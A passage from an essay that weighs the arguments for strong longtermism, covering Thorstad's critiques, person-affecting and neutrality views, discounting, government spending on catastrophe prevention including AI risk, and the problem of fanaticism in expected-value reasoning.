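In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to calculations by several longtermists.

The first alleged mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time over a long span. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in total. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be worth 100 million lives. His conclusion is correct if he means the cumulative risk over all ten million centuries. But for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the average risk must be below about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6.) That is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%, so if the average risk per century were 20%, this seemingly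 tiny reduction in cumulative risk would require a very large cut in it.

It also means that later generations have to keep the risk low. A single century with a 10% risk lowers humanity's chance of survival about as much as 100,000 centuries with a one-in-a-million risk each. Each generation would bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe, and nobody alive now can make later generations act responsibly.

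"Mistake" is a strong word for this, because Bostrom's figure is about right if the risk soon becomes very low. If surviving this century gave humanity an even chance of lasting the full billion years, lowering this century's risk by 2 × 10⁻⁸ would be enough to produce his result. He assumed something much like the time of perils without stating it.

The second alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything that an action doesn't affect. A world saved from a pandemic may still be destroyed by AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that, without a biological catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. If the total risk per century is r and the biological part is b, cutting the biological part by 1% this century adds only 0.01b/r centuries of life in expectation. The table shows how this changes their estimate of the cost per year of life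 saved by spending $250 billion on health systems.

| Basis for the risk estimate | Published cost | If total risk is 1% | If total risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | $31–1,600 | $3,000–150,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| Past attacks and wars | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad uses $100 per year of life as the benchmark for the best global health charities. The lowest published costs are near or below this benchmark, but all the corrected costs are far above it. He also gives lower costs for a programme that cuts biological risk in every future century, but the figures in the table are the fairer comparison because the $250 billion pays for only one century of better health systems.

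This objection is sound, and it applies whenever someone multiplies a high present risk by a long future without explaining how humanity would survive the other dangers. Thorstad adds that the risk and the number of future lives must be estimated together, because riskier futures contain fewer people.

The third alleged mistake is to assume that the population will stay close to the maximum that the Earth, or space, could support. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. In most rich countries the average has been below two for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world average settles at 1.66. The population then shrinks so quickly that at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe happens. With 30 billion lives at stake, AI work saves only 0.03 lives per $100, barely more than bednets,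 and many of those lives fall within the next hundred years.

Birth rates might recover if groups that have many children became a larger share of the population, or if technology made raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and that such groups would take many centuries to become a large share of the population. He adds that washing machines and fertility treatment have not stopped the decline so far.

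But many centuries are a short time on the scale of this argument. Present trends are reasonable evidence about 2200, but very weak evidence about the year 50,000. Even a 1% chance that ten billion people live in each century for a million years gives 10¹² expected lives, enough for AI work to do 40 times as much good as bednets. Thorstad suggests that if the decline continues, raising births might become more important than preventing extinction. That would weaken the case for reducing existential risk, but the best option would still matter mainly for its effects on the far future.

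Thorstad also revises Tarsney's model of space settlement, in which settlers travel outwards without stopping. He expects them to spend about 1,000 years filling each new planet before anyone has a reason to leave. With five light years between stars, this reduces the speed of settlement from 10% to 0.5% of the speed of light. For Tarsney's programme to match public health spending, nullifying events must then occur less than once in about 69,000 years, rather than less than once in 7,400.

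The change has a larger effect on Tarsney's argument from uncertainty, in which a one-in-a-million chance of a very favourable future made the programme worth 47 times as much as public health. At the slower speed, the same future contributes only about 0.04 times the value of public health. With Greaves and MacAskill's much higher estimate of what money can achieve, it would still contribute thousands of times that value.

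## Does the argument need a controversial view of future people?

Thorstad objects to the argument without disputing its moral assumptions. Like Greaves and MacAskill, he measures an outcome by its total welfare, so a good life that never begins counts as a loss. The third step of the standard argument, that an existential catastrophe would be an enormous loss, relies on this assumption and two others: that a benefit matters equally whenever it comes, and that future lives will be good on average. Philosophers and economists dispute all three.

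### If extinction is bad only for the living

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but people who never exist are not worse off for it. The calculation therefore excludes the 10¹⁴ future lives and counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today.

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 of AI work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻¹², which saves 0.008 present lives in expectation. The same amount spent on bednets saves 0.025, about three times as many. With a higher estimate of the risk, AI work saves more lives than bednets. If the risk from AI is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and $1 billion still removes 1% of it, $100 saves 0.4 lives, 16 times as many as bednets. The forum post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* made the same general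 point that extinction would mean more than seven billion premature deaths, even if creating happy people has no value.

But nearly all of this benefit comes within the next hundred years. Someone with a person-affecting view may have good reason to pay for AI safety, but it isn't the strong longtermist's reason.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on a controversial view of population. They reply that some AI catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, would still leave a large population. AI safety work would then affect how well future lives go, which matters on most moral views.

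This reply makes the argument depend entirely on risks that would leave a large future population worse off. Asteroids and pandemics threaten mainly to kill people, and so do many AI scenarios. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% covers every AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and they don't say how much of it would leave a large population. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake and each victim loses as much as a whole good life is worth, a share of 1 in 400 is enough for AI work to do ten times as much good as bednets. But estimating the share takes a further judgement, beyond the 0.1% and the 1%. The surveys are little help, because their questions are about deaths or combine extinction with disempowerment.

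It also matters whether those who are left are conscious. If an AI system replaced humanity with machines that feel nothing, the result would be like extinction on a person-affecting view. If the machines were conscious, the loss would depend on how badly their lives went. The question of consciousness doesn't arise if human beings survive under a dictatorship.

This reply still faces the non-identity problem. A dictatorship would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations its subjects would be different people from those who would otherwise have lived. If their lives are worth living, the regime hasn't made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. On narrow person-affecting views, outcomes that contain different people can't be compared, so the reply fails. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes narrow views implausible. On wide views,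 people in one future are paired with people in the other and their welfare is compared, so the dictatorship is worse and the reply works.

In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley argues against every version of these views, with one argument against the narrow versions and another against the wide ones. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson considers people who would reject longtermism even if we had promising ways to help vast numbers of future people. Wilkinson proves that they must accept severe theoretical problems, probably worse than those of accepting longtermism, and suggests that critics would do better to dispute the factual claims.

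### Neutrality about extra lives

A related view is that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher Kieran Setiya used this idea against longtermism in 2022, arguing that if extra lives don't improve the world, small risks of extinction can't outweigh every other concern. Katie Steele, who has a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, answered him in the handout for a talk on the same theme. Steele (2022) argues in *Neutrality about creating good lives* that neutrality has consequences just as strange as those it was meant to prevent.

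Neutrality has to mean that the larger and smaller populations are incommensurable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good either. If they were equally good, adding a person with a welfare of 4 would be as good as adding the same person with a welfare of 5, and the second is plainly better. The table shows what follows, using invented welfare levels for three people.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Cal |
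|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | never exists |

E only adds Cal to D, so it isn't worse than D. F is better than E, because it has more welfare, spread more equally. F therefore can't be worse than D, even though Bob is worse off in F and only Cal's existence makes up for his loss.

A gain to one person can likewise fail to make an outcome better. F only adds Cal to G, so F isn't better than G. E is worse than F, so E can't be better than G either, even though Bob is better off in E.

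The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". With enough extra people, it can cancel out any loss to the present generation, which is close to what critics dislike about longtermism. It can also cancel out any gain, so world peace might not count as better than extinction, because peace also adds many new people. In the abstract for the talk (Institute for Futures Studies, 2022), Steele concludes that the best way to resist longtermism is to challenge its empirical assumptions.

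This is a serious problem for Setiya, but it doesn't restore the third step. Strong longtermism requires the option that protects the future to be *better*, and greedy neutrality implies only that it is not worse.

### Would humanity recover from a smaller catastrophe?

Even someone who accepts total utilitarianism can doubt that extinction deserves special attention. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody was far greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the one that kills 99%, because the survivors could repopulate the Earth. His conclusion depends on how many children the survivors have, as Alexandrie and Eden (2023) point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the working paper behind their chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*.

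They measure the lasting harm of a catastrophe by its long-term value ratio, which is the share of all present and future lives lost, divided by the share of present lives lost. For extinction the ratio is 1, since both shares are 100%. A smaller catastrophe has a ratio below 1 if the population recovers.

The ratio measures cost-effectiveness if governments already divide their prevention budgets so that the last dollar spent on each danger does the same amount of good for people alive now. A donor who cares about the future should then add money where it secures the most future lives for each present life saved.

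The table shows what three standard models imply if half of humanity dies but factories and farmland survive.

| Model | What the survivors do | Long-run population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms determine family size | Have as many children as before | 50% lower | 1 |
| Barro–Becker (parents value both children and consumption) | Earn higher wages, so work more and have fewer children | More than 50% lower | Above 1 |
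| Malthusian (natural resources limit population) | Have more resources each, so have more children | Full recovery | Below 1 |

Only the Malthusian model supports Parfit's view, and it fits modern societies badly because birth rates have fallen as people have grown richer. If a war destroys capital in the same proportion as people, wages don't change, and the Barro–Becker model also gives a ratio of 1.

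Alexandrie and Eden then describe a rival to preventing extinction. Saving a life with bednets costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the Barro–Becker model holds for ever, each person saved and funded this way permanently raises the population by one part in eight billion. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, spending $100 this way adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives, over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden don't compare their result with Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI, which is 10¹² lives, nearly four times as large.

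As Alexandrie and Eden say, the calculation shouldn't be taken literally. The assumption about governments is also doubtful. If governments neglect extinction risks even by the standards of people alive now, the ratio understates how much extra money could reduce those risks. The forum post *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, which discusses the printed chapter, adds that donors can't buy protection against catastrophes of only one size. Better pandemic preparedness makes mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks all less likely.

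This weakens the claim that reducing existential risk is the best way to create value in the far future. It doesn't refute strong longtermism, because the value of the bednets and capital would also lie almost entirely in the far future.

### Discounting the future

Economists usually discount future money, partly because people in the future will probably be richer and gain less from an extra dollar. Pure time preference instead means giving less weight to a person's welfare just because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today matters as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

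Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument fails with even a modest rate of this kind. The next table covers the Earth-only future, with 100 million new lives a year for a million years, and includes only lives that start more than 100 years from now.

| Pure discount rate per year | Far-future lives at stake, after discounting | Lives saved per $100 of AI work | Compared with bednets |
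|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 4,000 times |
| 0.01% | 10¹² | 1 | 40 times |
| 0.1% | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.09 | 3.6 times |
| 1% | 4 × 10⁹ | 0.004 | 0.15 times |

For AI work to do ten times as much good as bednets, the discount rate has to be below about 0.04% a year. Settling space wouldn't necessarily allow a higher rate. In Tarsney's formula, the discount rate is added to the yearly rate of nullifying events, and on his inputs their sum must stay below 0.0135%.

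The argument therefore needs a rate of pure time preference of practically zero. Greaves and MacAskill report that almost all moral philosophers accept this, though only 38% of economists specialising in discounting did in a survey. The philosophers have the better case, because it is hard to see why pain should matter less just because it happens later.

A more plausible way to favour the present is to give people alive now a fixed multiple of the weight of later people, much as parents give extra weight to their own children. This weakens the argument far less, because the multiple doesn't grow with time. If each person alive now counted 100 times as much as a future person, AI work would still do 40 times as much good as bednets.

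### If the future is bad on balance

Preventing extinction does harm if the lives that follow are, on the whole, worse than nothing. If there is a 25% chance that the average future life is as bad as a good life is good, the expected value of the future is half what it would otherwise be, and at 50% it is zero. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the AI estimate is so high that the chance of a bad future would have to reach 49.9% before AI work did less than ten times as much good as bednets. This objection therefore defeats the argument only for someone who thinks bad futures are about as likely as good ones, or far more intense.

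Some people are neutral about creating happy people but think it bad to create miserable ones. Any very large future will contain some miserable people, so on this view extinction might be an improvement.

Greaves and MacAskill again reply that a long-lasting civilisation would exist either way in the AI lock-in cases, and that improving it is worthwhile even if it remains bad overall. This is a good answer for a pessimist who adds up welfare, but it covers only work that improves a lasting future. The same safety research might also prevent extinction, which the pessimist would count as a harm.

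### What present citizens should pay for

The dispute over future people would matter less if the interests of people alive today already justified a great deal of catastrophe prevention. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that they do, using the kind of cost-benefit analysis that the US government applies to road safety.

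They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next 100 years, they take Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and his separate estimate of 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together, these give a 17% risk of a global catastrophe over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

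Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost about $320 billion over ten years, though they allow for a cost of $400 billion. Roughly $176 billion would go to pandemic defences such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment, and $122 billion to a network for detecting new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Nuclear and AI measures would get up to $10 billion each.

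They value lives as Posner did, using the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation puts this at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The table gives their cautious calculation and the one they consider more reasonable.

| | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the decade's risk | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
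| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | 917,000 |
| Value of each life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Total benefit | $646 billion | $8 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefit, on the cautious estimate, is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

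The weak point is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it only by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. On their risk estimate, that is about a twentieth of the danger. But the superforecasters' medians for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or AI add up to only about 7% by 2100, or just under 1% per decade. A cut of 0.5 points would remove more than half of that risk, which is a lot to expect.

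The pandemic measures have firmer support. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad happen about once a century, so a reduction of that size would prevent one in five. The pandemic measures make up most of the package and cost about $30 billion a year, so they may be worth buying even if nothing worse than Covid-19 ever happens.

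The package can pass this test much more easily than it can match bednets on cost per life saved. If we count people in every country, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives for $400 billion, or $80,000 per life. Even a cut of 0.5 points costs $16,000 per life, four times as much as bednets. The package can be a bargain for American taxpayers, who value their own lives in millions of dollars, without being the best use of a philanthropist's money.

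### Jones's calculation for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

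In his model, society chooses what share s of its income to spend on reducing a single risk that it will face at the end of a fixed period. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. With v at 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000), and deliberately low values of 1% for δ and 0.01 for η, society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

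Jones's full calculation assumes a 1% risk in ten years' time, half of which is avoidable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The table shows how the best level of spending varies. The last two rows apply his equation to cases he doesn't consider.

| Assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline, counting only people alive now | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
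| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Baseline, plus future people equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% |
| Risk of 0.1%, counting only people alive now | 0 |
| Risk of 0.1%, plus future people equal in number to those alive now | about 5% |
| Baseline, plus 10¹⁴ future people | about 93% |

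Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. When only people alive now were counted, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $280 billion a year, while the funders on Manifund's list expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026.

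No data support Jones's assumption about what a year's GDP would achieve, but it is far more pessimistic than Greaves and MacAskill's. In his baseline, the first $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the risk, while Greaves and MacAskill assume it removes 1%. Jones still recommends enormous spending because he values a life at $10 million, 2,500 times the cost of saving one with bednets.

The baseline would mean spending over $4 trillion a year, far more than a field already short of people could use. Shulman and Thornley's figure of $10 billion for AI over ten years is a more practical guide to what governments could do soon. Jones makes a good case that present citizens should want to pay for any useful projects beyond that.

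### Where longtermism would ask for more

Counting the far future matters most when the risk is low. At 0.1%, the figure that Greaves and MacAskill use for AI over a century, people in Jones's model who care only about themselves have no reason to spend anything on reducing the risk. Counting one generation's worth of future people is enough to justify some spending, and that requires only ordinary concern for one's grandchildren, not strong longtermism.

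At the other extreme, counting all 10¹⁴ future lives would mean that society should spend 93% of its income for ten years. Shulman and Thornley call this kind of result overshooting. They think no democracy would accept such a policy, and they advise longtermists to ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports. They expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as the larger spending would, because governments would already be funding the best measures and because the effects of different measures overlap. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. Halving one of these chances lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but halving the other too removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

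Jones's model shows the same pattern. Spending 15.8% of GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and spending 93% lowers it only to 0.50%. But with 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the further reduction of 0.17 percentage points saves about 170 billion lives in expectation, roughly twenty times the number of people alive today. Reducing the risk by "almost as much" is therefore a good political compromise, but a strong longtermist can't regard the difference as small.

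Some measures help future people almost exclusively. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. It would save too few present lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They suggest that governments should also count what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

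The two approaches can also have different implications for how fast to develop AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since these people will die anyway and it might greatly extend their lives. To use invented figures, if people have 40 years left on average and a friendly superintelligence would give them 400, launching it would increase their expected years of life at any risk of death below 90%. Bostrom finds that high risks are often worth accepting, and that in many cases the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. He stresses in the forum version of the paper that he has left out other important factors, including the aim of minimising existential risk.

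The interests of people alive today can thus support both heavy spending on safety and a fast launch. A longtermist would be much more willing to wait, because one percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of 80 million lives if only people alive today count, and a trillion if 10¹⁴ future lives do.

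## Can expected value carry the argument?

Every comparison with bednets so far has multiplied a small probability by a very large number of lives and treated the product as equivalent to that many lives saved for certain. Greaves and MacAskill list two doubts about this method, fanaticism and cluelessness, among the weakest points in their case. Fanaticism means preferring a chance of an enormous benefit to a certain large one, however small the chance, if the enormous benefit is big enough. Cluelessness means being unable to say, even in expectation, which option has better long-run effects.

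Expected utility theory, the general form of this reasoning, is still the prevailing theory of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to it, all of which apply to the standard argument: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

### A thousand lives or a quintillion

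Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing, and most people feel that saving the thousand must at least be permissible.

It is hard to build a theory that gives this verdict without giving worse ones elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why with a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

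| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a good one, but a person who accepts all 50,000 dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

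- It is reckless (their word for roughly what others call fanatical), so that a big enough prize at any odds, however long, beats any certain benefit.
- It is timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If the ranking isn't timid, there is a series of trades like the devil's in which each ticket is better than the one before. If the ranking is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the ranking is reckless.

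One response is to stop using formal theories when the numbers get this large. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that people managed without decision theory for most of history and can set it aside when it leads to paradox without being irrational. But the paradox doesn't depend on expected value theory, so it remains even if we reasonably treat that theory as optional. Someone who rejects the last ticket still has to refuse one of the trades or give up transitivity.

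### The price of timidity

The simplest way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is already very close to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss in which heads brings ten billion happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. In a second version, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years, but tails brings one extra second of misery. The extra years add so little value that the extra second can matter more, in which case the first version is better.

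They also show that timid theories make choices depend on things nobody can affect. In the table, n and N are numbers of good lives, and p and q are probabilities.

| Prospect | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

On any timid theory, there are cases in which C is no better than B, even though N is a trillion times n and p is over a trillion times q. Suppose that the n lives in the first column are in a distant galaxy and nothing we do affects them. Choosing B then creates n lives with probability q, and choosing C creates N lives with probability p. On the theory, C is still no better than B, although it offers a trillion times as many lives at over a trillion times the probability.

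Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* raises a similar objection, using ancient Egypt as the example. If value has a limit, whether a donor should take a gamble today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians' lives went, so the donor might need to study ancient Egypt before deciding.

Wilkinson adds a dilemma about scale. Suppose that, under some theory, a one in a trillion chance of a huge prize can beat saving one life for certain, but can never beat saving a thousand. Multiplying every outcome in the one-life choice by a thousand then reverses the verdict, even though the odds and proportions stay the same. The theory can avoid this only if no prize at those odds beats even the slightest certain benefit. But then there must be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that a trivial benefit at the higher one beats an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

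These arguments are strong for anyone who measures value by total welfare, as Greaves and MacAskill do. Someone who thinks that extra lives add less and less value can accept that scale matters, but they would still have to explain why events in ancient Egypt should affect a choice made today.

### The price of fanaticism

In Wilkinson's example of the fanaticism he defends, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or spend it on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. A fanatic must choose the research even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

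Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results are a reason to distrust snap judgements, but they are weaker evidence against the judgement of someone who has understood the odds and still wants to save a life for certain.

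Fanaticism also has formal problems. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Whatever someone wins, they should therefore want to swap it for a new ticket, even though a new ticket is no better than the one they started with. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a problem of this kind, unless it gives up an even more basic principle. Reckless theories also imply that any chance of an infinite benefit beats any finite benefit.

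That last result should worry longtermists, because a donor who accepts fanaticism may have to compare AI safety with positronium research by asking which is more likely to produce infinite value. Effects on the far future would still determine the choice, as strong longtermism claims, but the estimates of 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ lives would no longer affect it.

Tarsney defines fanaticism as the view that reason *requires* us to prefer the long shot when its prize is large enough, and anti-fanaticism as the view that reason requires the opposite when the odds are long enough. Someone can reject both and hold that either preference is rational. On this middle position, a donor who preferred bednets to a sufficiently long shot would be making no mistake, which is a weaker conclusion than strong longtermists want.

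### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, no matter how large the prize is. Part of his reasoning is that we only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, because the wins eventually make up for the losses, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a gamble with a one in a trillion chance.

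Wilkinson answers that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that many people are making such decisions. If they all maximise expected value, some of their unlikely bets will succeed. This reply works if the bets are independent, but donors who want to prevent extinction are all betting on the same future. If 100,000 of them give $10,000 each to AI safety, together they provide Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion, but the chance that their money prevents a catastrophe is still only one in 100,000.

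A more serious problem for Monton is deciding what counts as one possibility. Suppose a charity will pick one of ten million sick people at random and cure them. Each person has a one in ten million chance of being cured, so a rule of ignoring outcomes that improbable would mean ignoring the whole programme, even though the programme is certain to cure someone.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with tail discounting. When the very best and very worst results of a gamble have a combined probability below a threshold, tail discounting uses them only to break ties. It handles the charity correctly but gives odd results near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, a prize with probability 0.000011 can still outweigh any certain benefit, which is hardly less fanatical. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule either gives fanatical results or leads to circular preferences.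 Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

Some philosophers still think a moderate theory is worth having. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, treats the fanatical verdicts as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory. Every option has serious problems, so it is reasonable to be unsure which to accept. Greaves and MacAskill conclude only tentatively that fanaticism doesn't undermine their argument.

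### How small are the probabilities?

They also reply that the argument doesn't need extremely small probabilities. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. It isn't fanatical to act on smaller chances than that. People sensibly wear seat belts and helmets, although driving 500 miles or cycling 35 miles carries only about a one in a million risk of death.

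For a person giving $10,000, the chance is one in ten billion. (The working paper gives the larger sum as $10 billion at this point, but its result requires $1 billion, the figure it uses elsewhere.) The paper's nearest everyday comparison is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. The paper concedes that the chance may be too small for an individual, if one takes the worry about fanaticism seriously.

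The next table applies their estimates to several sums of money. The last column uses a constant rate of 0.025 lives saved per $100 spent on bednets, which is generous for the larger amounts.

| Spending | Chance of preventing a catastrophe | Lives that bednets would save |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion on AI | 1 in 100,000 | 250,000 |
| $10,000 on AI | 1 in 10 billion | 2.5 |
| $250 billion on health systems | 1 in 2.2 million | 62.5 million |
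| $1.2 billion on finding asteroids | 1 in 300 billion | 300,000 |

The comparison with seat belts leaves out how much is sacrificed. Wearing a belt takes almost no effort, while spending $1 billion on AI safety instead of bednets means failing to save about 250,000 lives, with a 99.999% chance that the spending prevents nothing. Everyday precautions show that people are right to take one-in-a-million risks into account, but not that they should sacrifice a great deal for such odds.

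This reply also conflicts with an earlier defence of the AI estimate, that even a one-in-40-million chance would be enough if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would have to reject the estimate if it were more than ten times too optimistic. They would also have to ignore the larger futures, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the Solar System, multiplied by one in 100,000, is one in 100 million.

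However, society's $1 billion may simply be 100,000 donations of $10,000, so it is doubtful that society can be reasonable while each donor is a fanatic. Similarly, a driver who ignored the risk of each mile of a 500-mile drive would never wear a seat belt. These examples suggest judging a whole policy instead of each act, but there is no obvious rule for how many acts belong to one policy.

The longtermist can also question which probability the threshold applies to. Under tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million, a donor who looks only at the difference their gift makes sees a one in ten billion chance of a huge benefit, and ignores it. But if the donor looks instead at how the world might go, extinction from AI has a probability of 0.1%, far above the threshold, so the rule doesn't discard it. If a long future is also reasonably likely, shifting a one in ten billion probability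 from extinction to survival has almost the same expected value with the rule as without it. On this reading, the rule excludes positronium but not AI safety. This is a good reply for anyone who cares about the outcome and not about having personally made the difference.

### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

Most people think it is permissible to prefer a guaranteed 30 units of some good to a 50% chance of 100 units, although the gamble is worth 50 on average. Greaves and MacAskill argue that an altruist with this attitude has even more reason to be a longtermist, because reducing existential risk is a way of avoiding catastrophe.

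The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reaches the opposite conclusion in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* Greaves and MacAskill treat extinction as the bad outcome to insure against. Pettigrew disagrees because he considers a long future full of misery worse, and preventing extinction makes both happy and miserable futures more likely. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* presents a choice between two imaginary charities, the Happy Future Foundation and the Quiet End Fund. It concludes that even a slightly risk-averse philanthropist should donate to the Quiet End Fund.

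As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose extinction is worth 0, a long happy future +100 and a long miserable one −100. If humanity would have a 70% chance of the happy future and a 30% chance of the miserable one after surviving, preventing extinction is worth 70 − 30 = +40. An altruist who gives bad outcomes three times as much weight as good ones gets 70 − 90 = −20, and should prefer extinction.

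The result depends heavily on the chance of misery. If bad outcomes get three times the weight of good ones, preventing extinction does harm only if that chance is above 25%. At a 10% chance, bad outcomes would need more than nine times the weight. Being "slightly risk-averse" is therefore enough to reach this result only for someone who already thinks that the good and bad futures nearly balance. Pettigrew's argument also doesn't apply to work against a permanent dictatorship, since that work makes the worst outcome less likely.

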